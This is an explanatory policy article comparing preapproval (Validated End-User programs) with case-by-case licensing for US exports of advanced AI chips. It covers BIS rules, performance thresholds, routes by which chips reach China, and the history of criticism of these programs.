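# Preapproval or Case-by-Case Licensing for AI Chip Exports: The Dispute over Diversion to China

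## How the United States authorizes AI chip exports

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models, mainly to keep them from China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs the restrictions. It can preapprove a foreign buyer after vetting it once, so that deliveries need no further license, or it can require the seller to apply for a license. In July 2026 BIS published a list of recipients in the United Arab Emirates who may receive AI chips without a license, but in November it abolished the preapproval program that it had created two years earlier for foreign data centers. Critics think preapproval gives chips a route to China, while its defenders think licensing mostly adds delay.

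### Why Washington controls the chips

BIS first restricted AI chips in October 2022, for sales to China and Macau. When it revised the controls a year later, BIS (2023) explained that AI models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and surveillance tools. It added that China wants the chips so it can surpass the United States and its allies militarily. CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University, quotes the agency's more specific concerns, including automatic target recognition, guidance for hypersonic missiles and cyberattacks. BIS also wrote that it did not want to undercut American technological leadership or interfere unduly with trade, and much of the argument over preapproval comes from trying to meet that goal while also limiting the military risks.

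### What decides whether a sale needs a license

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern "dual-use" items, meaning commercial goods, software and technology that could also have military uses. The EAR still apply after an item leaves the United States, so reexporting it from one foreign country to another, or transferring it within one country, can also require a license. Under the "foreign direct product" rules, as Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains, the United States also claims authority over certain items that foreign factories make with US technology, even if those items never enter the United States. These rules allow BIS to regulate a chip that a Taiwanese plant makes and a Malaysian company buys.

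Whether a sale needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use. Each controlled item has a classification number. Advanced AI chips fall mainly under 3A090 and the servers that contain them under 4A090. Both are "advanced computing items" under the EAR.

Whether an export needs a license also depends on its destination. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries, not including Germany, to which exporting these items now requires a license regardless of the buyer. They include Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They also include countries such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, where BIS worries more about missile programs or the items being sent on to other countries.

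The end user can affect whether an export needs a license and whether BIS grants it. In CSET's 2023 examples, which use Nvidia's H100 data center chip, BIS would probably approve a sale to the Saudi subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud and probably refuse one to the Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. A sale to OVHcloud in Germany would need no license, but a sale to a German subsidiary of the Chinese company Tencent would. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign parties. Exports to them need a license, which BIS usually refuses.

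A sale that passes every other test can still need a license because of its end use, for example if the seller knows that a D:5 country's military intelligence service will use the chips. Morgan Lewis notes that "knowledge" under the EAR includes "reason to know" and awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot safely ignore warning signs. BIS issued a list of such signs in May 2025, including a data center that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling or floor space to run the servers it has ordered.

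If a sale needs a license, BIS reviews the application under a stated policy: a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or "case-by-case review", which favors neither outcome. Confusingly, people also use "case-by-case licensing" for the whole practice of requiring sellers to apply, including applications that face a presumption of denial. The dispute over preapproval is about this broader practice.

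### How BIS measures a chip

The main yardstick is total processing performance, or TPP. The 2023 rule defines it this way:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers in the calculation, and a chip that handles several sizes gets the highest TPP that any of them yields. Including bit length stops a designer from making a chip look slower on paper by switching formats. For example, 300 MacTOPS at 8 bits and 150 MacTOPS at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800.

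A data center chip falls into the strictest category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by the area of its logic circuits in square millimeters) is at least 5.92. According to CSET, without the lower threshold Chinese companies could have bought weaker chips in larger numbers.

An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, or roughly 500 MacTOPS at 16 bits. The TPP figure follows from a comparison by the news site TechCrunch, repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which equates 12 million TPP with the computing power of about 750 H100s or H200s. The H200 is Nvidia's later version of the H100. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, it has the same logic die but more and faster memory. TPP doesn't reflect this difference in memory, and BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy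 for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets a separate limit on memory bandwidth for chips going to China.

### One order of 10,000 chips

Suppose a company orders 10,000 H200s, or about 160 million TPP. The chips can lawfully leave in three ways.

When a sale needs no license, the seller makes every decision and no official reviews the sale beforehand. For a sale to a French cloud company with a data center in Germany, for example, the seller classifies the chips, checks who owns the buyer and looks for red flags. If the chips leave from the United States, the seller files a record in the Automated Export System, the government's database of outgoing shipments, and enters "no license required". According to a BIS question sheet hosted by the insurer Steamship Mutual, an exporter of ordinary goods certifies by filing that the goods qualify, and keeps its records for five years. Since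 November 2026 the seller also has to ask who will rent computing time on the chips.

A license exception lets a seller ship an item that would otherwise need a license, provided the sale meets stated conditions. Some exceptions require the seller to notify BIS in advance. One that BIS created in 2023 for gaming chips and weaker data center chips required at least 25 days' notice before a shipment to China.

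With a preapproval, BIS examines the buyer before an order is placed and grants it a standing authorization. The buyer might be a company on the UAE list or, until November 2026, a data center in the Data Center Validated End-User program. The seller of the 10,000 chips then only has to confirm that the sale fits the authorization's terms, and BIS may not learn of the order until much later. Under the general Validated End-User (VEU) program, which dates from 2007, the Code of Federal Regulations requires reexporters to report recipients, quantities and values once a year, by February 15. Chips delivered in January could therefore first appear in a report thirteen months later. The rest of the EAR still applies after preapproval, and the Legal 500 notes that the end-use and end-user restrictions bind recipients on the UAE list.

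When a sale requires a license, BIS reviews the order before the chips are exported. The seller files an application naming the parties, the items, the quantity and the end use. For AI chips, the application must also state the order's total TPP, according to the rules that CustomsMobile reproduces for August 2026. BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* describes the next steps. Within 9 days of registering the application, BIS approves it, announces an intent to deny it, returns it, or refers it to other departments, chiefly State, Defense and Energy. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and one that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection. If they disagree, the application goes to an operating committee, then an advisory committee, then a review board, and a department that still objects can appeal to the President. The time limits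 for all these steps total 90 days, the official maximum.

The 90-day count pauses while officials check the buyer on site before deciding, while another government gives assurances, and during any delay the applicant agrees to, so a review can take much longer than 90 calendar days.

If the 10,000 H200s were going to China, the seller would have to list in its license application any remote users from China and seven other countries. It would also have to certify that total shipments of the model to China and Macau are no more than half of those to American customers. An independent US laboratory would have to test samples of the chips before export. BIS can attach conditions to a license and revoke it without notice.

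A license covers a stated quantity and value, generally for four years, and the seller may spread it over many deliveries, so the term "per-shipment licensing", which commentators often use, is imprecise. The official rules on changes to an application, in the eCFR, refer to shipments "partially or wholly completed" against a license while it is valid. One license could cover ten deliveries of 1,000 chips each over several years, with no new review before the last, although the seller must report any material change in the facts. Any further chips would need a new license. Licensing is therefore closer to preapproval in practice than the term suggests, but a license fixes the quantity in advance and makes the seller name the transaction, while a preapproval need not do either.

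### How chips can end up serving China

Diversion means the movement of controlled chips to a buyer, place or use that BIS has not authorized. In the simplest form, a buyer in a permitted country takes delivery of the chips and resells them to China, perhaps through middlemen. The chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, described sellers reexporting restricted Nvidia chips from countries without license requirements, and reported a meaningful number of H100s on clouds and marketplaces inside China. Documents collected at the time of sale help only if they are accurate and the servers are not moved afterward.

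Chinese companies can obtain chips without smuggling by buying them through overseas subsidiaries. The 2023 rule addressed this by requiring a license for any buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the buyer operates. In May 2025, BIS caused confusion by saying it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration that had restated some older controls. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance that, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), confirmed that the 2023 requirement had remained in force. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* described the intervening year as a loophole and said it was unclear how many chips had been sold through it. If the requirement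 never lapsed, some of those sales may have been violations. The episode is a poor test of either preapproval or licensing because sellers may have thought they needed neither.

Chinese companies can also use chips remotely, without importing them, by renting computing power from a data center in, say, Malaysia and training their models over the internet. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's earlier advice that providing computational capacity fell outside the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Much of this rental was therefore lawful, so "diversion" is a loose term for it. CSET had pointed out the gap in 2023. The November 2026 rule now requires a supplier to get a license if it knows that a data center will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or parents in D:5 countries or Macau. That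 threshold equals about 750 of the 10,000 chips in the example above.

### The positions in the dispute

Critics of preapproval want BIS to examine each deal before chips ship, because a buyer or middleman can exploit an approval given long before the order. Defenders answer that a standing approval spares trustworthy buyers months of delay and lets the U.S. government set security terms in advance. The AI Diffusion Rule had a similar aim. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes it as giving access to those willing to accept safety and security measures. Others would allow very large sales to places such as the Gulf states, but only under strict monitoring of where the chips are and who uses them.

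### Chronology

- June 2007: BIS adds the Validated End-User program to the EAR.
- October 7, 2022: BIS restricts exports of AI chips and the computers containing them to China and Macau.
- October 17, 2023: BIS lowers the chip thresholds and extends the controls to 43 more countries and to overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies.
- October 2, 2024: BIS creates the Data Center VEU in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024).
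- December 5, 2024: BIS publishes removals from the VEU program together with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).
- January 15, 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- December 8, 2025: President Trump announces that the United States will allow H200 sales to China, as BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) recounts.
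- January 2026: The House passes the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22, according to the technology vendor Introl in *BIS Export Policy Shift*.
- January 15, 2026: BIS moves H200-class chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- May 31, 2026: BIS confirms that Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries need a license.
- July 2026: BIS eases chip exports to the UAE and lets listed recipients there buy without a license.
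- November 19, 2026: BIS's remote-access rule takes effect, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports; it also abolishes the Data Center VEU and adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

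## How the Validated End-User program worked

BIS created the Validated End-User program for facilities in China and adapted it 17 years later for foreign data centers. In every version, a buyer gives the US government detailed information about itself, a committee of officials decides whether to trust it, and BIS publishes its name, its address and the items it may receive. The versions differed in how much a buyer had to disclose and promise, and in whether BIS capped the quantity it could receive.

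### Facilities in China

When BIS added data centers to the program in October 2024, it renamed the older version "General VEU" and restated its rules. General VEU covers only China and India. To apply, either the seller or the buyer asks BIS for an advisory opinion and lists every item the buyer wants, by classification number.

The End-User Review Committee, made up of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, then evaluates the buyer rather than a particular order. It asks whether the buyer has engaged only in appropriate end uses, has obeyed US export controls, and can guard against misuse and diversion. It reviews the buyer's technology roadmap (what the buyer plans to build) and technology control plan (how the buyer keeps controlled items and know-how from unauthorized people). It also considers the buyer's relationships with US and foreign companies and the export controls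 of the country where the buyer operates. The committee can require officials to visit the site before approval, and it considers whether the buyer agrees to later visits. A buyer that is not approved can still receive items under ordinary licenses.

The entries on BIS's public list are narrow. In October 2024 the entry for Boeing Tianjin Composites, which dates from 2007, allowed one street address in Tianjin to receive machine tools without a license, but only tools with an accuracy no better than 13 microns. Under the entry for Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, several depots could receive the equipment itself, while the company's Shanghai headquarters could receive only technology for developing or producing it. These entries did not state quantities, so an approved buyer could order as many of the listed items as it liked.

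Approved buyers in China may use the items only for civil purposes, while those in India may also use them for military purposes. Neither may use them for activities that the EAR prohibit everywhere, such as weapons of mass destruction programs. Items that BIS controls because they could help build missiles or help police forces abuse people are not eligible. The buyer has to keep the items at its own facility or one it can show it effectively controls, and it needs BIS's permission to pass them on.

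The seller handles most of the paperwork. Before the first shipment, it must get a signed certification from the buyer about the end use and compliance with the program. It must also tell the buyer in writing which goods it is shipping under the authorization, though one notice can cover many shipments. Only reexporters have to send BIS the yearly report. BIS reviews the records of sellers and buyers "on a periodic basis" and can inspect them on site. The regulation sets no interval for these reviews, so how closely BIS monitors a buyer after approval depends mostly on how often it chooses to check.

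BIS can revise, suspend or revoke the status, in whole or in part. The buyer must promptly report any material change in what it told the committee. Friedman and O'Casey (2024), in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, reported that BIS removed three companies from the program in December 2024, in the same rule that added 140 parties to the Entity List. A chip plant that loses the status can lose more than the ability to skip license applications, because BIS's list also exempts some approved facilities from its end-use rules on advanced chip production. BIS has since ended the status for foreign-owned chip plants in China.

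### The data center version of October 2024

The Data Center VEU was open to operators in any country to which AI chip exports then required a license, except D:5 countries such as China. General VEU had let controlled goods into China under supervision. BIS designed the new version to supply data centers in places such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam while keeping the computing power away from adversaries. An approved center could receive any controlled item it needed to operate, including networking equipment, but not military items or items BIS controls for missile or policing reasons.

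An application had to contain everything that General VEU required, plus information specific to data centers:

- a list of current and potential customers, unless the law or some other exceptional circumstance prevented it
- any business activity or corporate relationship with parties on the Entity List, the Military End-User List, or the sanctions lists of the Treasury and State Departments
- the physical security of each site that would house the chips, and the rules on which employees could enter it or log in to its systems
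- an information security plan covering cyber defenses, activity logs, staff vetting and responses to incidents
- for cloud providers, how they would identify their tenants and manage their access
- an estimate of how much computing power each end use needed
- the design of the network, its service providers, and a plan to keep prohibited technology and vendors out of the supply chain

Officials could compare the estimate of computing power with the order and the customer list, and ask why an operator with a few small customers wanted 10,000 chips. They could make the same comparison for a license application, but only for that one transaction.

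The committee also considered whether the host government had given the United States assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. BIS told interested operators that their governments would need to contact the Commerce and State Departments to provide these assurances. A small company in a country with poor relations with Washington would probably have struggled at this step, even if its security was good.

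If the committee approved, BIS would send the operator a letter listing the permitted items and any conditions, which BIS said it would tailor to the risk. It said, for example, that an operator might have to bar anyone working for a party on the Entity List, admit US inspectors, and not provide computing power above set thresholds to "entities or countries of concern". The last condition would have limited remote access by Chinese companies two years before BIS regulated such access generally. But these were only examples, so BIS could have left some of them out of a letter.

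After that, a delivery needed no license if the items, name and address all matched the published entry, according to Nixon Peabody's *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024). An approved operator could move chips within the country only between its own approved sites, and it needed separate permission to send them abroad. Selling used servers to a local dealer, for example, would have broken the terms.

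Operators had to report to BIS twice a year, by July 15 and January 15. Each report had to include the current inventory, when each delivery arrived and who received it, how the operator was using its computing power, and what each customer did with its share. A chip that arrived on January 2 would appear in the July report, more than six months later. That delay is much shorter than the thirteen months possible under General VEU, but still long enough for someone to remove servers and ship them elsewhere. Because operators wrote the reports themselves, a dishonest operator could list chips it no longer had until US officials came to count them, and the rule didn't specify how often they would come.

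Under both versions of VEU, conditions attached to particular items, including security terms, lapse if BIS stops requiring a license to export those items to the operator's country. The operator would then no longer have to honor those conditions for chips it already had.

BIS estimated, as part of a paperwork calculation, that the new rule would produce ten applications. The estimate doesn't cover how many would succeed, but it suggests that BIS had a handful of large operators in mind.

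### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS rewrote the program only three months later, in the AI Diffusion Rule. In the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Biden administration argued that the world's AI should run "on American rails" and that the rule would simplify licensing for both large and small orders. The rule offered several ways around its worldwide license requirement, and which ones a buyer could use depended on the size of its order and the location of its headquarters.

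According to the full text in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), from the AGORA collection of AI laws and policies, the rule gave the most favorable treatment to the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based and operating in those places could generally buy chips under a license exception. BIS would presume denial for Macau, the D:5 countries and companies based there. Preapproval mattered for the countries between these two groups, which made up most of the world. I will call them "middle countries".

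BIS split the Data Center VEU in two:

- **Universal VEU** was for companies with headquarters in the United States or a partner country. One approval covered data centers anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries. BIS aimed to decide complete applications within 30 days.
- **National VEU** was open to companies from anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries. Each approval covered one country, and a company that wanted to build in three countries needed three.

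A company with Universal status had to notify BIS 180 days before the first chips went to a new data center and 60 days before moving chips between countries. The notices would have given BIS time to object. The Census Bureau notice *New BIS License Types* describes the process for National applicants as intensive, with interagency review. For a company in a middle country, BIS also required an arrangement between that country's government and Washington. If either government withdrew, the company could lose its status.

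### What a company could place in one country

The October 2024 version contained no fixed limit on quantity. The AI Diffusion Rule did. For a Universal company, the limits depended on T, the total AI computing power that the company and its parents and subsidiaries owned, measured in TPP:

- in any one middle country: at most 0.07 × T
- in all middle countries together: at most 0.25 × T
- outside the United States, for US companies: at most 0.50 × T

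A US cloud company might own 200,000 H200s after placing the order for 10,000 in the earlier example. At about 16,000 TPP each, T would be 3.2 billion. The company could have up to 224 million TPP in Malaysia, or 14,000 chips, so the order would fit if it had no more than 4,000 there already. It could have up to 50,000 chips across all the middle countries, spread over at least four of them, and at least 100,000 would have to stay in the United States. A company half the size could have only 7,000 chips in Malaysia, so the same order alone would exceed the limit by 3,000.

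National VEU instead had fixed caps that rose each quarter until 2027. The caps applied per company and per country, and they counted everything installed so far, not just that quarter's purchases.

| Period | Cap per company in one country (TPP) | Approximate number of H100s or H200s |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 39,600 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 98,900 |
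| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 267,000 |
| 2027 | 5.06 billion | 316,500 |

A Malaysian company with National status could thus have easily received the 10,000 chips, and by 2027 it could have had more than 300,000 in Malaysia alone. A Universal company would have needed about 4.5 million chips worldwide for 7% of them to reach that number. The main advantages of Universal status were speed and the ability to build in many countries under one approval.

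Buyers without either status faced much tighter limits. Each could get 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 chips, without a license. Beyond that, BIS would presume approval of license applications until a country had received 790 million TPP, about 49,400 chips, from 2025 through 2027. All such buyers in the country shared that allocation, which BIS could double if the government gave assurances. Once a country reached its allocation, BIS's policy was to deny further applications. National companies' chips did not count toward the allocation.

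One approved company could eventually hold more than six times as many chips as all the unapproved buyers in its country would normally receive through licenses. This gave large operators a strong reason to accept the security terms. It also meant that companies whose individual orders BIS did not review would hold the largest concentrations of chips, so a mistake in vetting one of them could have done far more harm than a mistake on a single license.

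### The security terms

The October version had left most details to the operator's own plans and to BIS's letter. The AI Diffusion Rule set them out in BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, which applied to both Universal and National companies. BIS promised not to add other conditions for approving Universal applicants, but National applicants might face more, depending on where they were.

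Under the guidelines, an approved company, including its parents and subsidiaries, could not have ties to military or military-intelligence end users, such as research agreements. It had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment made by companies from Macau or the D:5 countries. It also had to report investments and loans from those places, except small stakes in publicly traded companies.

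The company had to maintain a chain of custody for chips on their way to the data center, use vetted shippers, and inspect and count the chips when they arrived. It had 30 days to report theft, loss or tampering. The server area could have no windows, and the building needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. The data center's systems had to meet security controls in line with FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year.

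People who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a D:5 country could not have unescorted access. Those who had worked for a company based in a D:5 country needed additional vetting. These rules would have denied unescorted access to a former Chinese civil servant, for example, but not necessarily to a former Alibaba engineer.

National applicants also had to explain how they could show that chips had not left the country. BIS suggested using "ping times", the time a message takes to travel from a chip to a secure server and back. Signals in optical fiber travel roughly 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometers away. A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip has been stolen, since network congestion can also cause it. In a small country, a 1,000-kilometer radius could include several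 neighbors, so the servers would have to be close and the replies faster.

Twice a year, companies had to account for the chips at each facility, including those that had failed, gone missing or been resold. Under National VEU, these chips did not count against the cap, which is sensible for an honest company that needs to replace broken hardware. But a company that sold chips to China and reported them as broken could have ordered replacements without using more of its allowance. The guidelines required disposal procedures that officials could verify, but these would help only if someone checked the discarded chips.

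The rules on computing rental were weaker in some respects than those of October 2024. An approved company needed BIS's permission to train the most advanced closed AI models (those whose developers had not published the weights, the numbers a model learns in training) in a middle country, or to rent out chips for a company based outside the partner group to train them. But the guidelines explicitly allowed renting out chips for inference, which means running a model that is already trained. They banned support for Chinese military and intelligence bodies, but a Chinese commercial company could still have rented chips to serve its users. BIS also stopped requiring Universal companies to provide customer lists, and operators no longer had to describe in their half-yearly reports how they and their customers were using the computing power. Although the government would have known more about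 where the chips were, these changes would have left it with less information about who was using them.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required exporters to comply with most of the rule from May 15, 2025, but delayed the toughest standards, on baseline data center security, AI-specific cybersecurity and personnel, until January 15, 2026. A company could therefore have won approval by promising to meet those standards later, and received chips in the meantime.

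### Non-enforcement and removal

Two days before the May 2025 compliance date, BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that BIS also promised a formal rescission and a replacement. Neither came for 18 months. The VEU guidelines were still in the published regulations in August 2026, and it was unclear which parts of the rule still applied. The January 2025 text had replaced the October 2024 version, so an operator could not simply return to the older procedure.

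BIS formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule in its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026) both confirm that this also removed the Data Center VEU. BIS did not restore its October 2024 version.

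BIS had to add every validated end user to its published list, but there is no public sign that it ever approved a data center under either version. The government had made some preparations, including codes that exporters would enter on their filings for Universal and National shipments (C76 and C77). As far as the public record shows, though, the Data Center VEU was never tested, so there is no known case of chips reaching China through it or of its inspections keeping chips out. The older General VEU does have a record, but mostly for chipmaking equipment and other industrial goods in factories, which are harder to move than servers and can't be rented out over the internet.

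## The case for ending preapproval

Because there is no record of the Data Center VEU in use, critics of preapproval argue mainly from the older program for factories in China. They say buyers exploited that program, or could exploit it, but their objections differ. In 2008 critics worried that Chinese companies would pass American goods to the military. They asked BIS to suspend the program until it fixed particular faults, not to abolish it. In 2025 BIS itself called the program a loophole, objecting that foreign chipmakers had a privilege American ones lacked.

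### Military ties among the first approved buyers

BIS approved its first five companies in October 2007. Three months later, the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, which studies the spread of weapons technology, argued in *In China We Trust?* (2008) that two of the five should never have qualified. It had traced who owned the two companies.

One was Shanghai Hua Hong NEC, a chip foundry. Its majority owner, through a chain of companies, was China Electronics Corporation, a state conglomerate that also makes military electronics. The US Justice Department had described another of the conglomerate's subsidiaries as a "technology procurement arm of the People's Liberation Army", and the State Department had penalized a third subsidiary under a law on arms proliferation to Iran and Syria. The other company was BHA Aerocomposite Parts, which made aircraft components. One of its owners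 was AVIC I, the state company that built China's fighters and bombers. Its American co-owners, Boeing and Hexcel, had recently paid to settle export control cases. The allegations against Hexcel included three unlicensed shipments of carbon fabric to China. Under the new program, Hexcel could send BHA the same fabric without applying for a license.

The Wisconsin Project explained that an approved buyer could divert goods by ordering more than its factory needed and passing the surplus to a military affiliate. BIS might not see the order until the annual report, and the buyer might lose only its approved status. The group also suspected that convenience had influenced the choice of companies, because BIS had advertised that the first five approved accounted for 18% of the value of licensed exports to China in 2006. Edward Markey, then a member of the House of Representatives, raised the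 findings in a letter to the Commerce Department and asked whether the program had "unwisely reduced controls", according to Export Law Blog.

All of this was a prediction. The program was only three months old, and the Wisconsin Project didn't identify any item that an approved buyer had diverted. Its best documented case came from the 1990s, when American machine tools from the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas ended up at a Chinese factory that produced fighters and cruise missiles. Individual review did not prevent that diversion, since the tools had been exported under a license. But officials discovered it because of conditions attached to the license, and the Wisconsin Project argued that VEU shipments would not carry such conditions. The group also noted that Commerce had licensed radar-related equipment in the early 1990s to a China Electronics subsidiary that later sold a radar to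 Iran. That is weaker evidence because it doesn't show that the subsidiary used the American equipment to build the radar.

The group wanted BIS to suspend the program while Congress's auditors investigated. If the program resumed, the group wanted BIS to automatically reject any company with a parent that makes military products that could use the goods in question. Taken literally, this rule would exclude any joint venture of Boeing, which makes military aircraft for the United States. A narrower rule, limited to parents that supply the militaries of arms-embargoed countries, would have excluded both companies that worried the group.

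### Inspections that China had not agreed to

In September 2008, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended in *Export Controls* that Commerce suspend the program for China, but its objection concerned inspections rather than the choice of buyers.

Commerce had described on-site reviews as critical to the program, and approved companies had to accept them. But in October 2007 China's Ministry of Commerce barred Chinese companies from hosting foreign officials for export control inspections without its permission. The only agreement in place, a classified one from 2004, covered checks on licensed goods and required a statement from the Chinese government about the end user. The VEU rules didn't require these statements. When Commerce asked the first five companies to get them anyway, some suppliers went back to licenses to avoid the trouble.

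Commerce also had no settled procedure for choosing whom to inspect. It circulated a draft in April 2008, ten months after creating the program, but the other departments had still not agreed to it in September. The US export control officer in Beijing told GAO that she knew of no procedures for the visits. BIS had not visited any of the five companies before approving them, because officials already knew them from past license applications.

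Commerce rejected the recommendation. According to eWeek, the department called GAO's "fundamental premise" incorrect and said the 2004 agreement and its general procedures were enough. In January 2009, BIS (2009) announced that it had agreed with China on procedures for the program, which formally removed GAO's main ground for a suspension. The announcement didn't describe the procedures, so it is hard to judge how much access they gave inspectors.

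Licensing had a similar weakness. From fiscal 2002 through 2007, Commerce approved 1,466 licenses to send semiconductor equipment and materials to China, and 903 of them required a check after delivery. GAO found that such checks remained limited even after the 2004 agreement, though Commerce would not let it publish the number of checks. A foreign government that keeps inspectors out weakens both systems, but it probably weakens preapproval more, because officials have not reviewed each sale beforehand and rely more on checks after delivery.

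GAO also doubted BIS's argument that approving well-known buyers would improve security by freeing staff to scrutinize obscure ones. Few sellers were using the program. Only one of the three companies approved for semiconductor equipment or materials had received any through the program by June 2008, and about 6% of US exports of chipmaking equipment to China had gone through it. A senior Commerce official told GAO that, with applications rising every year, any time saved might only let the department maintain its existing level of oversight.

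The Data Center VEU's terms on host-government assurances and US inspectors later addressed some of GAO's criticism. That criticism is a good argument for securing inspection rights before approving anyone, but a weaker one for ending preapproval.

### Project 2025 and other recent critics

Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's plan for a conservative presidency, includes a chapter by Gilman titled *Department of Commerce*. He argues that adversaries have exploited America's open economy to acquire technology, and that the government made this easier by loosening export rules between 2008 and 2016. He proposes "eliminating license exceptions" for countries of concern, chiefly China and Russia, and denying licenses to countries that do not permit adequate end-use checks. The chapter never mentions the VEU program, though Project 2025 is sometimes treated as a source of the case against preapproval.

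VEU is a separate authorization, not a license exception, so the first proposal would not cover it. Gilman's reasoning would still apply, since he thinks every company in China must ultimately serve the state. If so, no amount of vetting could make a Chinese buyer trustworthy. The same reasoning counts against case-by-case licensing for China, which Gilman accepts. He would prohibit or control all exports to countries of concern, except for a good cause such as humanitarian aid. He does not apply the reasoning to buyers in places such as the Gulf, and he wants closer technological integration with allies.

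The chapter may have influenced BIS. In April 2025 the National Law Review's *A Roadmap for Export Controls?* (2025) pointed out that two of the chapter's listed authors, James Rockas and Robert Burkett, were by then deputy under secretary and chief of staff at BIS. Four months later BIS acted against the foreign chip plants, though it did not cite Project 2025 as a reason.

Other recent criticism is about weak enforcement. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, responded to the May 2026 guidance on Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries with *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), which argued that American firms may have sold an "untold number" of advanced chips to Chinese firms for over a year. These sales already required licenses, but BIS failed to enforce the requirement, so abolishing preapproval would not have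 helped. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, likewise responded to evidence of smuggled chips by asking for better checks on buyers after the sale, which BIS could demand under either system.

### The chip plants in August 2025

On August 29, 2025, BIS ended VEU status for the remaining foreign-owned chip plants in China. The decision covered the tools, materials and technology those plants use to make chips. It did not cover AI chips.

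The rule, BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), removed three names from the public list: Samsung China Semiconductor, SK hynix Semiconductor (China) and Intel Semiconductor (Dalian). Intel's name was out of date because the Korean company SK hynix had already bought the Dalian plant. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC then announced that its plant in Nanjing would lose its status too. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*, TSMC's approval had never been public, although approved buyers are usually all listed.

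In 2023 the Biden administration broadened the approvals for the Samsung and SK hynix plants to cover everything subject to the EAR except certain extreme ultraviolet equipment, which prints the finest circuits. BIS based its case on that expansion. In *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), it called the program a "Biden-era loophole", although the Bush administration had created it in 2007. BIS also complained that no US-owned plant in China had the same privilege. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, spoke of loopholes "that put U.S. companies at a competitive disadvantage".

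BIS did not accuse any of the companies of diverting equipment, misreporting what they received or breaking the terms of their preapproval. It used "loophole" to mean a privilege that it had deliberately granted and now considered unfair. That may be a good reason to withdraw the privilege, but it isn't evidence that preapproval leads to diversion.

The companies had 120 days from the rule's publication to obtain licenses, so their status ended on December 31. BIS said it intended to approve applications that kept existing plants running and refuse those that expanded capacity or upgraded technology. This policy is a better security argument for ending preapproval than the one in the press release. A plant could keep modernizing under an approval with no limit on quantity and almost none on items, whereas licensing gave BIS a chance to object. BIS could probably have reached much the same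 result by narrowing the list of items each plant could receive, but it would have been difficult to separate replacement parts from upgrades in a published list.

The change added a lot of paperwork. BIS expected about 1,000 additional license applications a year and estimated they would take 495 hours. That figure covers only filling in the forms, at about half an hour each. ArentFox Schiff warned that BIS's estimate left out TSMC's applications, and that BIS was already slow to issue licenses and might not act in time to prevent disruption. BIS has since given the Korean companies annual licenses.

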